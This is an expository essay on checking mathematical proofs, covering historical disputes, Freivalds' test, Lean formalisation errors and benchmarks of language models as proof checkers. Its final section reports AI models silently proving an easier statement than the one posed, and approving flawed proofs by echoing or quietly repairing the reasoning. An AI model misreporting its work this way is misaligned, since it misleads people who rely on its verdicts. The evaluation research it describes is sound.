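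A sphere has a similar whole number that no smooth deformation can change. It is the number of times that arrows perpendicular to the surface, one at each point, cover all possible directions, with a sign for orientation. For the ordinary sphere, the number is +1. Bott expected −1 for the inside-out sphere. If he had been right, Smale's theorem would have contradicted the known fact that this number cannot change.

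But the count is +1 for both the ordinary sphere and the inside-out one. Moving every point x to −x turns the sphere inside out. The perpendicular arrow at each point is the cross product of two directions that lie in the surface. The move reverses both directions, so the two minus signs cancel and the arrow keeps its direction. The count is 1 for every smooth sphere of this kind, however it passes through itself, because it is always half the sphere's Euler characteristic, which is 2.

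Smale was right. Within a few years Arnold Shapiro had worked out an explicit way to turn a sphere inside out, and *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists sphere eversion among the theorems that now have formal proofs.

Bott's objection looked like the most reliable type, a contradiction with an established theorem. The theorem was true and applied to spheres, but Bott inferred the value for the inside-out sphere from the case of the circle instead of calculating it, which takes one line. An objection is itself an argument, so any of its steps can be wrong. A critic can avoid most false alarms of this sort by writing out the whole calculation before announcing a contradiction.

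### Kapranov, Voevodsky and Simpson

In 1990 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem about describing spaces by algebra. A space can be described, up to continuous stretching, by its points, the paths between points, the deformations between paths, the deformations between those, and so on. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that this works for every space even if the rules for combining these paths and deformations have to hold exactly, not just up to a further deformation. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that the ordinary sphere is an exception, because part of the information about how its two-dimensional pieces interact is lost when the rules are exact.

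Both papers stood for 15 years. Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be* (2015) recounts that Voevodsky went through the details for years, still convinced that his theorem was right, and confirmed the error only in the autumn of 2013. He said that he and Kapranov had proved the statement in all the difficult cases, but that it was false in the simple case, which they "never bothered to check". He then added a warning to his publication list that Simpson had shown the main theorem to be false.

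Voevodsky gave his explanation for the delay in a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*. Simpson had a counterexample but couldn't show where the original proof went wrong, so it wasn't clear which paper was wrong. Voevodsky and Kapranov had considered a similar criticism and had persuaded each other that it didn't apply. Both had strong reputations, and although other mathematicians stopped using the theorem, nobody challenged them about it.

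If a reader had trusted each argument at 90% before learning that they conflict, her trust in each should then have dropped to about 47%, with a small chance that both were unsound. That is far from the certainty Voevodsky describes. She could have made progress by checking the counterexample, which was the easier argument to check because it concerned one familiar space. If careful reading had raised her trust in Simpson's argument, leaving the conflict aside, from 90% to 98%, her trust in the theorem would have fallen to about 15%, without anyone finding the bad step.

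A global objection can be correct and still fail to persuade the author. Authors know the details of their own proof far better than those of the counterexample, and they feel more certain of the proof each time they reread it without finding a mistake. Hume thought that confidence ought to grow with each rereading, but the increase should be much smaller when the same person rereads the proof with the same blind spot.

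### The abc conjecture

Mochizuki and his critics have disagreed about his claimed proof of the abc conjecture for more than eight years. The conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c with a + b = c and no common factor. It compares c with r, the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. In 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r is 30, much smaller than c. The conjecture is that, for every exponent above 1, only finitely many such triples have c greater than r raised to that exponent, which would make examples like this unusual.

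In March 2018 Scholze and Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. *Why abc is still a conjecture* locates the problem in Corollary 3.12 of the third of Mochizuki's papers. Very roughly, the argument uses two copies of the same mathematical setting. One contains a quantity q, and the other contains its powers q, q⁴, q⁹ and so on, up to q raised to a large square j². A link between the copies matches these powers with q itself, treating them as bare symbols with no record of which powers they were. The proof then compares sizes across the link.

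To compare them, one has to put the measurements from both copies on a single number line. Write D for a quantity that grows with the powers of the primes involved, d for the quantity that is supposed to limit it, and ℓ for a large prime. Scholze and Stix compare two approximate inequalities:

- With the factors j²: −D/(2ℓ) ≤ (ℓ + 1)/4 · (d − D/6)
- Without them: −D/(2ℓ) ≤ (ℓ + 1)/4 · d − D/(2ℓ)

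The first version implies that D/6 is at most about d, the kind of bound Mochizuki needs. In the second, D cancels and leaves 0 ≤ d, which is no use. Scholze and Stix argue that anyone who matches the number lines consistently gets the second. If the factors are kept, a measurement carried through both copies and back to its starting point is multiplied by j². On the last day Mochizuki told them that a certain "blurring" in his method absorbs the discrepancy. They answered that the blurring would have to be at least of the order of ℓ², which would make the inequality useless.

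This objection is partly local, since it names a step. But they reached it in the manner of a parallel argument, by running the proof in a much simpler setting where they treat Mochizuki's many copies of an object as one object. They offer four defences of doing so:

- Mochizuki had agreed to some of the simplifications.
- The discussions in Kyoto were at nearly the same level, and he had agreed that this didn't obscure the essential ideas.
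- He hadn't been able to convince them that the more drastic simplifications were illegitimate.
- They were certain that the problem would remain if one restored all the details.

None of the four proves that the simplification is harmless. The first two rely on Mochizuki's agreement, the third leaves it to him to show a difference, and the last only reports their confidence.

In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)*, Mochizuki (2018) rejects the simplification for this part of the theory, though he writes that he had accepted it for some others. He says his proof uses Theorem 3.11 to place the objects from both sides in a common container, which introduces some indeterminacy, and compares them there instead of carrying a measurement around a loop. He argues that the contradiction arises in a modified theory that Scholze and Stix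 made up, and that it is always easy to get a contradiction by confusing objects that an argument keeps apart.

Mochizuki is right that treating two objects with the same properties as one can lead to a false conclusion. The numbers i and −i, the two square roots of −1, have exactly the same algebraic properties, but treating them as one number gives 2i = 0. An algebraist can say at once what depends on keeping them apart, such as the fact that they add up to 0 although neither is 0. A convincing defence of Mochizuki's proof would similarly state something that is true while the copies are separate, fails once they are merged, and makes the inequality follow. Scholze and Stix, however, report that using the obvious identifications never caused a problem that Mochizuki's more elaborate ones would have solved, and that in their version Theorem 3.11 becomes trivial but not false.

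James Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, came to share the critics' view. In a comment on the physicist Peter Woit's blog post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, he compares the theory to a program with a syntax error whose author runs the left half on one computer and the right half on another, so that no error message appears. In this comparison, Scholze and Stix ran the whole program on one computer. The comparison assumes that the two halves belong on the same computer, which Mochizuki denies. Mochizuki (2025) objected to Boyd's account in his own report.

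Joshi (2025) takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*. He holds that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete because Mochizuki never properly shows that his copies are different. In his view, Scholze and Stix noticed this but wrongly concluded that different copies can't exist. Joshi claims to have supplied what was missing. Woit reports that Mochizuki and Scholze both disagree with Joshi, and that the experts Woit asked were pessimistic about Joshi's proof.

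Publication in a journal didn't settle the matter. The journal that accepted Mochizuki's papers is published by his own institute, and he is its chief editor. Woit's *Latest on abc* quotes Scholze's response that his judgement had not changed in any way.

The most useful new evidence comes from attempts to prepare the theory for Lean. Mochizuki's *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) outlines the disputed step in Lean code. Project LANA, a separate group at ZEN University in Japan, has worked on the theory in earnest since 2024 and is in regular contact with him. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) reports that in July the group still couldn't say whether the proof is correct. Many of its members don't see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. They don't rule out a gap, but they say they may not understand the theory deeply enough.

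So people who had every reason to want the proof to work got stuck in the same place as Scholze and Stix, without relying on their simplification. That makes a real gap more likely, though not certain. Timothy Chow, in another comment on Woit's blog, explains why Lean may not end the dispute either. A formal proof along Mochizuki's lines would vindicate him, but if nobody manages to write one, he can blame the people who tried. Only a formal disproof of the conjecture could show that no such proof exists.

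A disproof of the abc conjecture now looks even less likely. On 7 December 2026 Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working with Claude, had proved it along with several other famous statements. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) notes that he had so far released only the Lean statements, with a placeholder for each proof. If he releases correct proofs, Mochizuki's conclusion will turn out to be true, as Kempe's did, but it will still be an open question whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11.

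## Checks that can be written as procedures

Mochizuki and his critics are stuck because someone has to judge whether a simplified argument is still the same argument. Some checks require no such judgment. The clearest example is a test that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. It checks the product of two matrices, which is much simpler than a research proof.

### Freivalds' test

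A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two n × n matrices A and B, one takes each row of A with each column of B, multiplies the entries in pairs and adds the results. The product has n² entries and each needs n multiplications, so for n = 1,000 the school method takes a billion. Suppose someone hands over a matrix C and says that it equals AB. Freivalds' test goes like this:

1. Write down a column r of n numbers, tossing a coin to make each one 0 or 1.
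2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two answers differ, C is wrong. If they agree, start again with a new r.

A correct C always passes, because A(Br) is the same as (AB)r. The saving comes from never multiplying two matrices together.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose C is the same as this product except that it has 51 in place of 50.

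| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

Half of the possible columns expose the error. The University of Washington's *Lecture 13* proves that the share is never lower. Let D be AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Row i of Dr is then d times the jth number in r, plus terms that depend only on the other numbers in r. If the coin for the jth number is tossed last, those other terms already have a fixed total t, so row i will be t if the coin gives 0 and t + d if it gives 1. These can't both be zero, so at least one of the two outcomes exposes the error. Each trial therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most ½.

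After 20 trials, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, multiplying a matrix by a column takes a million multiplications. One trial does this three times, so 20 trials take 60 million multiplications, 6% of the work of recomputing the product. Drawing the numbers in r from d possible values instead of two lowers the bound for each trial to 1/d (University of Washington, *CSE525*). Two trials with numbers from 0 to 999 are therefore about as reliable as 20 with coin tosses.

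A failed trial shows which row of C contains an error, but not which multiplication or addition went wrong. If the arithmetic is exact, the test never rejects a correct product. Its error bound depends only on the random choice of r, so it holds even if someone designed C to deceive, provided they didn't know r in advance. The numerical tests in earlier sections have no such guarantee, and Brent's false identity can pass them.

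### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, extended this idea to programs in general. Suppose a program P is meant to compute some function and has just given an answer for the input x. A checker is another program that can run P as often as necessary, on x and on other inputs, without examining P's code. It has to meet two conditions:

- If P is right on every input, the checker approves the answer, apart from a tiny chance of error.
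- If P's answer for x is wrong, the checker reports a fault, again apart from a tiny chance of error.

If program P is right about input x but wrong about another input, the checker may give either verdict. The checker must also be faster than any program that computes the function, not counting the time P takes, so it can't redo the calculation and perhaps repeat the same mistake. A grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research funding, places program checking between the older practices of proving a program correct, which is hard, and testing it on examples, which gives no guarantee. A checker gives a precise guarantee about the particular answer it checks.

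A checker exists for the graph isomorphism problem, which Friedland tried to solve. Suppose a program P reports that two networks G and H are different. The checker picks one of them at random, shuffles the names of its points, and runs P to test whether the result is the same network as G. If G and H are different, a correct P answers yes whenever the checker picked G and no whenever it picked H. If they are the same, the shuffled network gives no clue about which one it came from, so P's answer fails to match the pick half the time. P then has about a one in a million chance of passing twenty rounds. If P instead reports that G and H are the same, the checker uses further runs of P to match every point of G with a point of H, and then compares the links directly.

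In the "different" case, the checker works much like a critic raising a global objection. It derives what else would follow if P were reliable, without first establishing whether the answer is right or looking for the faulty line of code. However, it tests only one answer at a time. A theorem usually covers infinitely many cases, and no random sample of them can rule out an exception elsewhere.

### Proofs that a reader can spot-check

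To get a similar guarantee for theorems, we have to sample the proof instead of the cases. Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund and several colleagues proved the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem in 1992. It gives a way to rewrite any formal proof so that a reader can check it by looking at a few randomly chosen symbols. The number of symbols doesn't depend on the proof's length, and the rewritten version is longer than the original by at most a polynomial factor. If the original proof was correct, the reader always accepts. If the claim has no proof of the stated length, the reader rejects with probability at least ½, whatever the supposed proof contains. Repeating the check 20 times reduces the risk of accepting such a claim to about one in a million.

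A false proof might contain only one bad line, but the rewriting spreads the effect of that line over the whole text. The main idea, explained in lecture slides from Georgetown University, is that any two different inputs will differ almost everywhere once encoded as polynomials.

In arithmetic that keeps only remainders on division by the prime 1,000,003, a list of 1,000 numbers determines one polynomial of degree at most 999 that takes those values at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000. A table of the polynomial's values at all 1,000,003 points encodes the list. Two different polynomials of degree at most 999 can agree at no more than 999 points, so changing one number in the list changes at least 999,004 values in the table. A reader who compares the old and new tables at one random point will almost certainly notice the change. The full theorem takes much more work, since the reader also has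 to test that the text is close to the values of some polynomial and that this polynomial encodes a valid proof.

None of this helps with a paper as its author wrote it. An ordinary proof has no built-in redundancy, so a referee who reads 20 random lines of a 10,000-line proof has only a 0.2% chance of finding a single bad line. Adding the redundancy requires a complete formal proof, and a paper with gaps isn't one. Once a formal proof exists, spot checks are also less necessary, because a computer can usually check every line, as it did with all 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof.

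The guarantee also concerns the claim, not the argument. If the claim is true and has a short enough proof, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the check will reject a bad one. Like testing a theorem's consequences, the check might not have caught Kempe's error.

### Looking for counterexamples by computer

People who write formal proofs have tools for testing a statement before they try to prove it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) briefly describes two from the proof assistant Isabelle. Quickcheck tries random values. Nitpick looks for a small finite structure that violates the statement, by translating the search into a satisfiability problem and passing it to a solver. The proof assistant Lean has a random tester called "plausible", and a newer tool called Chako connects Lean to a program that searches for finite counterexamples.

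The statement that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers a and b is false in Lean. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, so a − b has to be given some value even when b is larger than a, and Lean's designers chose 0. With a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is therefore 0 + 3, which isn't 2. A random tester finds a failure like this almost at once.

Random testing works less well when few values satisfy the hypotheses. If a theorem assumes that a² + b² = c², only about one in 10,000 random triples of numbers from 1 to 100 does. A tester that discards the rest may report no counterexample after testing very few cases. Random testing also needs statements that a computer can evaluate, which excludes most claims about infinite objects. The counterexample finder Nitpick can handle more abstract statements, but it will miss an exception that appears only in large structures.

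A theorem prover can go further and try to prove that the statement is false. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's public collection of 7,559 Lean statements. The company's AlphaProof system regularly tries to prove and disprove statements in the collection. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses the same format for 68 of the collection's open problems, all inspired by Paul Erdős, and accepts a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. Even a perfect prover might not settle every statement, because some may be neither provable nor disprovable from Lean's axioms.

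Lean also warns about names that a proof introduces and never uses, which can include hypotheses. As described earlier, an unused hypothesis in an informal proof may reveal an error. But if Lean has accepted the proof, the proof is correct, so the theorem must be true without the hypothesis. The author has probably either proved more than she intended or misstated the theorem in Lean.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

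The Lean kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what its author intended. Even a small slip in writing the statement can change its meaning.

| Intended meaning | What the Lean text meant | A test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| All coefficients of a polynomial are odd | The zeros beyond its last term must be odd too | Does 1 + x qualify? |
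| A group's growth is at most C·nᵈ for n ≥ 1 | The bound must also hold for n = 0 | Do pairs of integers qualify? |
| N is the smallest period of a repeating word | No smaller number, not even 0, is a period | Does any word have a smallest period? |
| Four primes use the digits 1–7 and 9 once each | Each prime is itself one of those digits | What do the four primes add up to? |

The polynomial and group examples come from *Formal Conjectures*. In Lean, every polynomial has infinitely many coefficients, all zero from some point on. Since zero is even, no polynomial satisfied the definition, and any theorem beginning "if all the coefficients of f are odd" was vacuously true. In the group definition, the growth function is 1 at n = 0, but C·0ᵈ is 0 for any positive d, so only a constant bound could hold.

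Ammanamanchi and colleagues found the example about words in CombiBench, an AI benchmark. Every word trivially repeats after 0 letters, because each letter equals itself, so no positive N could be the smallest period. The hypotheses contradicted each other, so a prover could deduce anything from them.

*Ax-Prover* (2025) reports how an AI prover exposed the mistake about primes. The sum in the intended problem is 190, because the digits 2, 4, 5 and 6 can't end a two-digit prime and so must be the tens digits. The Lean version required four different primes from the numbers 1 to 7 and 9. These could only be 2, 3, 5 and 7, which add up to 17. The system proved the negation of the statement, and the researchers could then see what had gone wrong.

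Mistakes of this kind are common. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on about 10,000 statements in 13 versions of five benchmarks and found 398 defects that a computer could confirm, including 79 counterexamples. Because the versions overlap, these counts don't give an error rate. *Formal Conjectures* gives a better indication. Its maintainers audited a sample of 100 of their own statements and found that 14 didn't match the intended meaning, which they treat as a minimum. Of those 14, only three were weaker than intended, while four were unprovable and seven had shifted slightly without becoming easier.

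The maintainers have corrected 291 wrong formalisations. In 140 cases someone had mistranslated the source, for example by dropping a hypothesis, and in 103 someone had overlooked how Lean treats an operation or a type of number. In 39 cases the source itself had left something out or contained a mistake. One Erdős problem was whether infinitely many values f(n) of a polynomial of degree k are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. The answer is trivially no if some such power divides f(n) for every n. Several attempts to write the problem in Lean led the maintainers to add a condition excluding this case, to find other missing conditions, and to reach a better version of the question.

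In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős Problem 124, which concerns writing whole numbers as sums of powers. Nguyễn (2025) started a discussion of it, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, and within an hour Buzzard replied that someone needed to confirm that the formal statement was right before everyone went crazy. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until the AI found a trivial proof. The rule about suspiciously easy results applies here, although the error was in the formal statement rather than the proof. *Formal Conjectures* mentions a different defect, an unintended extra hypothesis, which did not matter because Aristotle's proof never used it.

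Some problems have no single right reading. Problem 741 involves the density of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of the numbers up to N that belong to the set as N grows. That share may never settle on one value, so mathematicians also define an upper density, from its largest long-run values, and a lower density, from its smallest. Adamczewski and Bloom note that an AI system disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the lower-density version is still open.

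Formalising a proof can also introduce a wrong statement. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol spent eight days formalising almost the whole paper in Lean. Someone found a problem two days later by comparing the Lean version with the manuscript, not by testing a consequence. The main theorem in Lean relied in two places on extra hypotheses that nobody had derived from the paper's assumptions, so Lean had accepted a different theorem from the one in the paper.

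Testing is still the best protection against wrong definitions, since two people can read the same wrong definition and both see what they expect. More than a third of the entries in *Formal Conjectures* are tests or basic facts about definitions. Contributors check special cases by proving that a definition gives the right answer for a well-understood object. Simple automatic searches also catch some of the crudest failures. *Lean-GAP* (2026) lists AI-written statements whose entire conclusion is "True", and others where the central concept is defined as "True", so that every object has the property.

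The risk depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026) points out that statements about integers are relatively safe, because they don't rest on long chains of definitions. The Riemann hypothesis is less safe, so the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's statement as well as his proof. Mathlib's version excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value but Lean must assign one. Mathlib also contains a proof that its zeta function has the correct value at s = 2, π²/6, which a wrong definition would be unlikely to give.

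### The critics' checks as steps

Freivalds' test fixes the claim, the way of choosing test cases and the rule for rejecting C in advance. The checks from earlier sections can be written in the same form, but each has at least one step, shown in bold, that has no fixed rule.

**Special cases.** The input is the statement of the theorem. The output is a counterexample, or a case that the theorem has survived.

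1. List the hypotheses and everything the theorem allows to vary.
2. **Choose a case whose answer you can work out without using the theorem.**
3. Confirm that the case satisfies every hypothesis.
4. Work out the answer and compare it with what the theorem predicts.

Fixed rules can help in choosing which cases to test. "Set each quantity to 0, to 1, and to its largest value" would have exposed the wrong formula for the bucket-shaped solid, and "try the shortest list" exposes Weber's false proof about primes. But no list of standard cases includes the four-dimensional cube together with a new way of analysing it. Checking that a case satisfies the hypotheses is routine only if they are worded precisely; Lakatos's pupils argued at length about whether a cylinder is a polyhedron.

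**Consequences that are too strong.** The input is the statement and what experts already know. The output is a consequence and a judgement of how credible it is.

1. **Choose known results to combine with the theorem.**
2. Derive a consequence.
3. Search the literature for a proof, a refutation or a heuristic argument.
4. **Decide how likely the consequence is to be true.**

A computer can check the derivation if someone writes it in Lean. The final step needs no judgement when the literature contains a refutation, as it did for Xu and Zhou's theorem. Otherwise it needs judgement, which can change, as it did for the bound of C√p log p on prime gaps.

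**Unused hypotheses.** The input is the statement and its proof. The output is a false theorem that the same proof would establish.

1. **For each hypothesis, mark every line that relies on it, directly or through a cited result.**
2. Delete a hypothesis that has no marked lines.
3. Look for a counterexample to the theorem that remains.

A written proof can be hard to check because it may rely on a hypothesis without mentioning it. The short argument that 3 divides n whenever it divides n² needs 3 to be prime. If the proof doesn't say so, the reader has to decide whether the author knew that or forgot it.

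**Parallel arguments.** The input is again the statement and the proof, and the output is a false conclusion that the same reasoning supports. Of the four steps that Lang's telephone call illustrated, outlining the proof is the easiest. Listing the properties the proof uses, finding another object that has them and deciding that every step still holds all need judgement.

A critic could use a proof assistant such as Lean for some of this work. She would write the outline for an unspecified object, with each of the paper's lemmas as an assumption, and have Lean confirm that the lemmas imply the conclusion. She would then substitute an object for which the conclusion is false, such as the Davenport–Heilbronn function. At least one lemma must fail for this object, and she can look for it. If the paper's proof of that lemma uses only properties that both objects share, the proof is wrong. Lean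 can't judge this from an informal text, but the critic now has to examine the proof of only one lemma instead of a hundred pages.

A **barrier check** takes a proof and a theorem about what a class of methods cannot do. It gives either a reason why the proof must fail or the step where the proof goes beyond those methods.

1. Write down the condition that defines the class.
2. **Go through the proof and decide whether each step meets it.**

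The other checks are shorter.

| Check | Input | Steps | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the chain | A proof's intermediate statements | Take the middle one; **decide whether it is true**; keep the half with the error | A shorter stretch that contains an error |
| Conflicting papers | Two results that can't both be true | Confirm that their definitions match; **choose which argument to verify first**; write it out in full | The paper with the mistake, if the verification succeeds |
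| Results that follow too easily | A theorem and a list of open problems | See which problems it settles; **decide whether that is suspicious**; try to derive something false | A refutation, or a reason to read more closely |
| A method that looks too weak | A proof's methods and earlier attempts | **Look for the new idea; ask why others missed it; compare the result with what was known** | An opinion |

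The judgements in these lists carry different risks. A critic who chooses a poor special case wastes her time but does no harm to a correct theorem, because she has nothing to report unless she finds a counterexample that others can verify. She can therefore guess freely, or have a computer make millions of guesses. But when she decides that two arguments are the same, or that a consequence is too good to be true, her judgement is part of the objection. If it is wrong, she raises a false alarm, and making more guesses produces more false alarms.

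## Whether language models make such checks and can be trained to

A language model can easily make the millions of guesses needed to search for counterexamples. It is harder to tell whether models have the judgement that the other checks require, because most studies of AI proof checking measure something else.

Take the argument "n × n = 3x, thus 3 divides n", which divided the mathematicians in Weber's experiment. A model could respond to it in three ways:

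- **A verdict.** The argument is invalid as written.
- **A located error.** The last step relies on 3 being prime without saying so.
- **A global objection.** The same words would prove the false version with 4 in place of 3.

Judging a proof, raising a global objection to it and locating its error are different abilities. A model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and it can raise a sound global objection without identifying the step that fails. The word "global" also causes confusion, because papers on language models often use it for whole-text grading, in which a model gives one verdict on a complete proof. A model can do this without considering what else the argument would imply.

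### Grading whole texts and checking steps

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) compared whole-text grading with step-by-step checking on 21 AI-written proofs. The proofs answer questions from First Proof, a challenge in which mathematicians posed problems from their own research before publishing the solutions. Experts had judged 11 proofs valid and 10 invalid. Sun counted an invalid proof as caught only if the model also pointed to a bad step.

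| Method (average of three runs) | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole text | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole text | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's step-by-step method | 8 | 10 |

Sun's method makes the model write out a longer derivation of every step, with a proof or a source for each outside theorem. It accepts a proof only after verifying all the steps. If it makes no progress for five rounds in a row, it rejects the proof even though it has found no error.

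This method caught every invalid proof, including one that the other three methods repeatedly accepted. It also failed to verify three valid proofs, because they relied on conventions that specialists take for granted. Two of these proofs invert the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated definition allows zeros there, but people who work with such matrices assume the entries are positive. Human readers also disagree about how much an author may leave out.

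Reading one sentence at a time also gave 18 correct verdicts out of 21. The more elaborate method got one more invalid proof right but one fewer valid proof. That is an improvement if accepting a wrong proof is worse than rejecting a valid one, but 21 proofs are too few to rank the methods. Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when asked only to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that Gemini's training data included First Proof material, which is plausible because the material is public. The wording of the request may also have helped.

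In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on AI-written proofs for olympiad-level problems. Human experts had already graded the proofs. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected, so random guessing would score 50%. The models' averages ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A strict prompt that demanded step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's score by about 27 points, because it made the model reject correct proofs.

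Step-by-step checking helped in one study and hurt in the other. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model checking each step may miss how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent inconsistency. Sun's method partly guards against this by re-examining every supposed flaw before rejecting a proof.

Step-by-step checking can also accept wrong proofs. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted the failed AI answers to First Proof into four types, using comments by the mathematicians who had set the questions. In one type, each local step is correct but nothing ensures that the steps fit together. For example, a model that had to smooth a surface with corners did so correctly near each corner, but never showed that the smoothed pieces agree where they overlap. A checker that checked each passage separately would accept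 this proof.

An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, try to cover both levels with a system of the same name that writes proofs of open research problems and checks them in two stages. The first, structural stage compares the claimed theorem with the original problem word by word, because models sometimes prove an easier statement instead. It also looks up every citation and checks that the proof's subgoals together imply the main claim. Only proofs that pass are then checked step by step. With GPT-5.5 writing and checking the proofs in separate sessions, QED accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts who had proposed the problems accepted all 17.

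Seventeen successes in a row are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16%, or higher if several of the proofs came from the same project. An and colleagues don't say how many of the 197 rejected candidates were correct. None of the checks in the structural stage tests whether the argument would also prove something false, although the stage may sound like a set of global objections.

### Rejecting a proof for the right reason

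In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out that most research on supervising AI systems scores only the judge's verdict, and that far fewer studies test whether a judge who rejected a flawed solution found the real flaw. They argue that without this information we can't be confident that a method will still work on new problems, and they provide five datasets in which experts have marked the errors.

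Finding the error in a proof is much harder than judging whether the proof is correct. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built 713 test cases, each a machine-learning paper into which Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 5 had inserted one serious error. They then asked five models, including those two, to list the passages most likely to contain it. GPT 5 did best, with the error among its top three passages in 19.2% of cases and among its top ten in 39.1%. All five models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better. The errors were also artificial, and many machine-learning papers rest on experiments rather than proofs.

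Scoring by location gives no credit for a global objection. If a model had answered one of Sun's invalid proofs by showing that the same reasoning would establish something false, it would have failed the test unless it also named a bad step. But scoring only the verdict can't distinguish that model from one that guessed correctly.

Naik and colleagues come closest to testing one of the critics' checks. They noticed that a small model, GPT-OSS-120B, approved bad proofs by either repeating the flawed reasoning and agreeing with it, or supplying a missing argument and crediting the author with it. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to search for prompts that prevent this. The search produced 12 prompts. For 137 of 140 incorrect proofs, at least one of these prompts led the model to identify the error correctly.

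One of these prompts, the "False Lemma Verifier", tells the model to list every lemma in the proof and try to refute each with a simple example, such as a small integer or a star-shaped network. This is a special-case test applied to the lemmas instead of the theorem. It rarely rejected a correct proof but missed many errors, as one would expect of a check that reports only explicit counterexamples. The prompt also tells the model to reject any proof with a false lemma, which is too strict because an author can often restrict an overstated lemma to the cases she needs.

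Naik and colleagues then looked for prompts that also accept correct proofs. The final set uses 8 different prompts across 12 calls and accepts a proof if at least 8 calls approve it. It raised the small models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points, but it no longer includes the False Lemma Verifier. Running the best single prompt 12 times worked less well than running different ones. One model's repeated answers to the same question aren't independent checks because they can repeat the same mistake, as can two critics who share a mistaken belief.

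### Recognising false theorems

There is more evidence about whether models can test a theorem without seeing a proof. Gehrunger and his colleagues' searches of arXiv papers show that a model can refute published theorems when it looks for counterexamples. They don't show whether a model notices that a theorem is false when asked to prove it.

Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Beyond Benchmarks* with a test called BrokenArXiv. They ask models to try to prove conjectures that a recent paper has refuted. The models can use software for calculations but have no internet access. A model gets 0 points for claiming a proof, 1 for changing the statement without saying so, 2 for admitting that it changed the statement or couldn't prove it, and 3 for saying that the statement is false. A model that always gave up would therefore score 66.7%.

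| Model | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| Always giving up | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7% | 49.7% |

Only two of these five models do better than always giving up. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, never claimed to have proved a false statement in its 168 responses to the August questions. It identified the statement as false in 77 of them and reported finding no proof in the other 91. Giving up on a false statement is honest, but a critic needs to know that the statement is false. Still, 77 out of 168 is impressive, because mathematicians had thought most of these statements true or worth conjecturing.

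Models do more of this when asked to either prove or refute a claim. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) took one conjecture from each of 200 randomly chosen recent papers and asked OpenAI's models to prove or refute it, with up to three attempts. The models produced 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A new session of the same model then reviewed each answer, and 84% passed. No expert checked the answers, and a model reviewing its own work may repeat its mistakes, so we shouldn't treat these counts as the number of problems solved.

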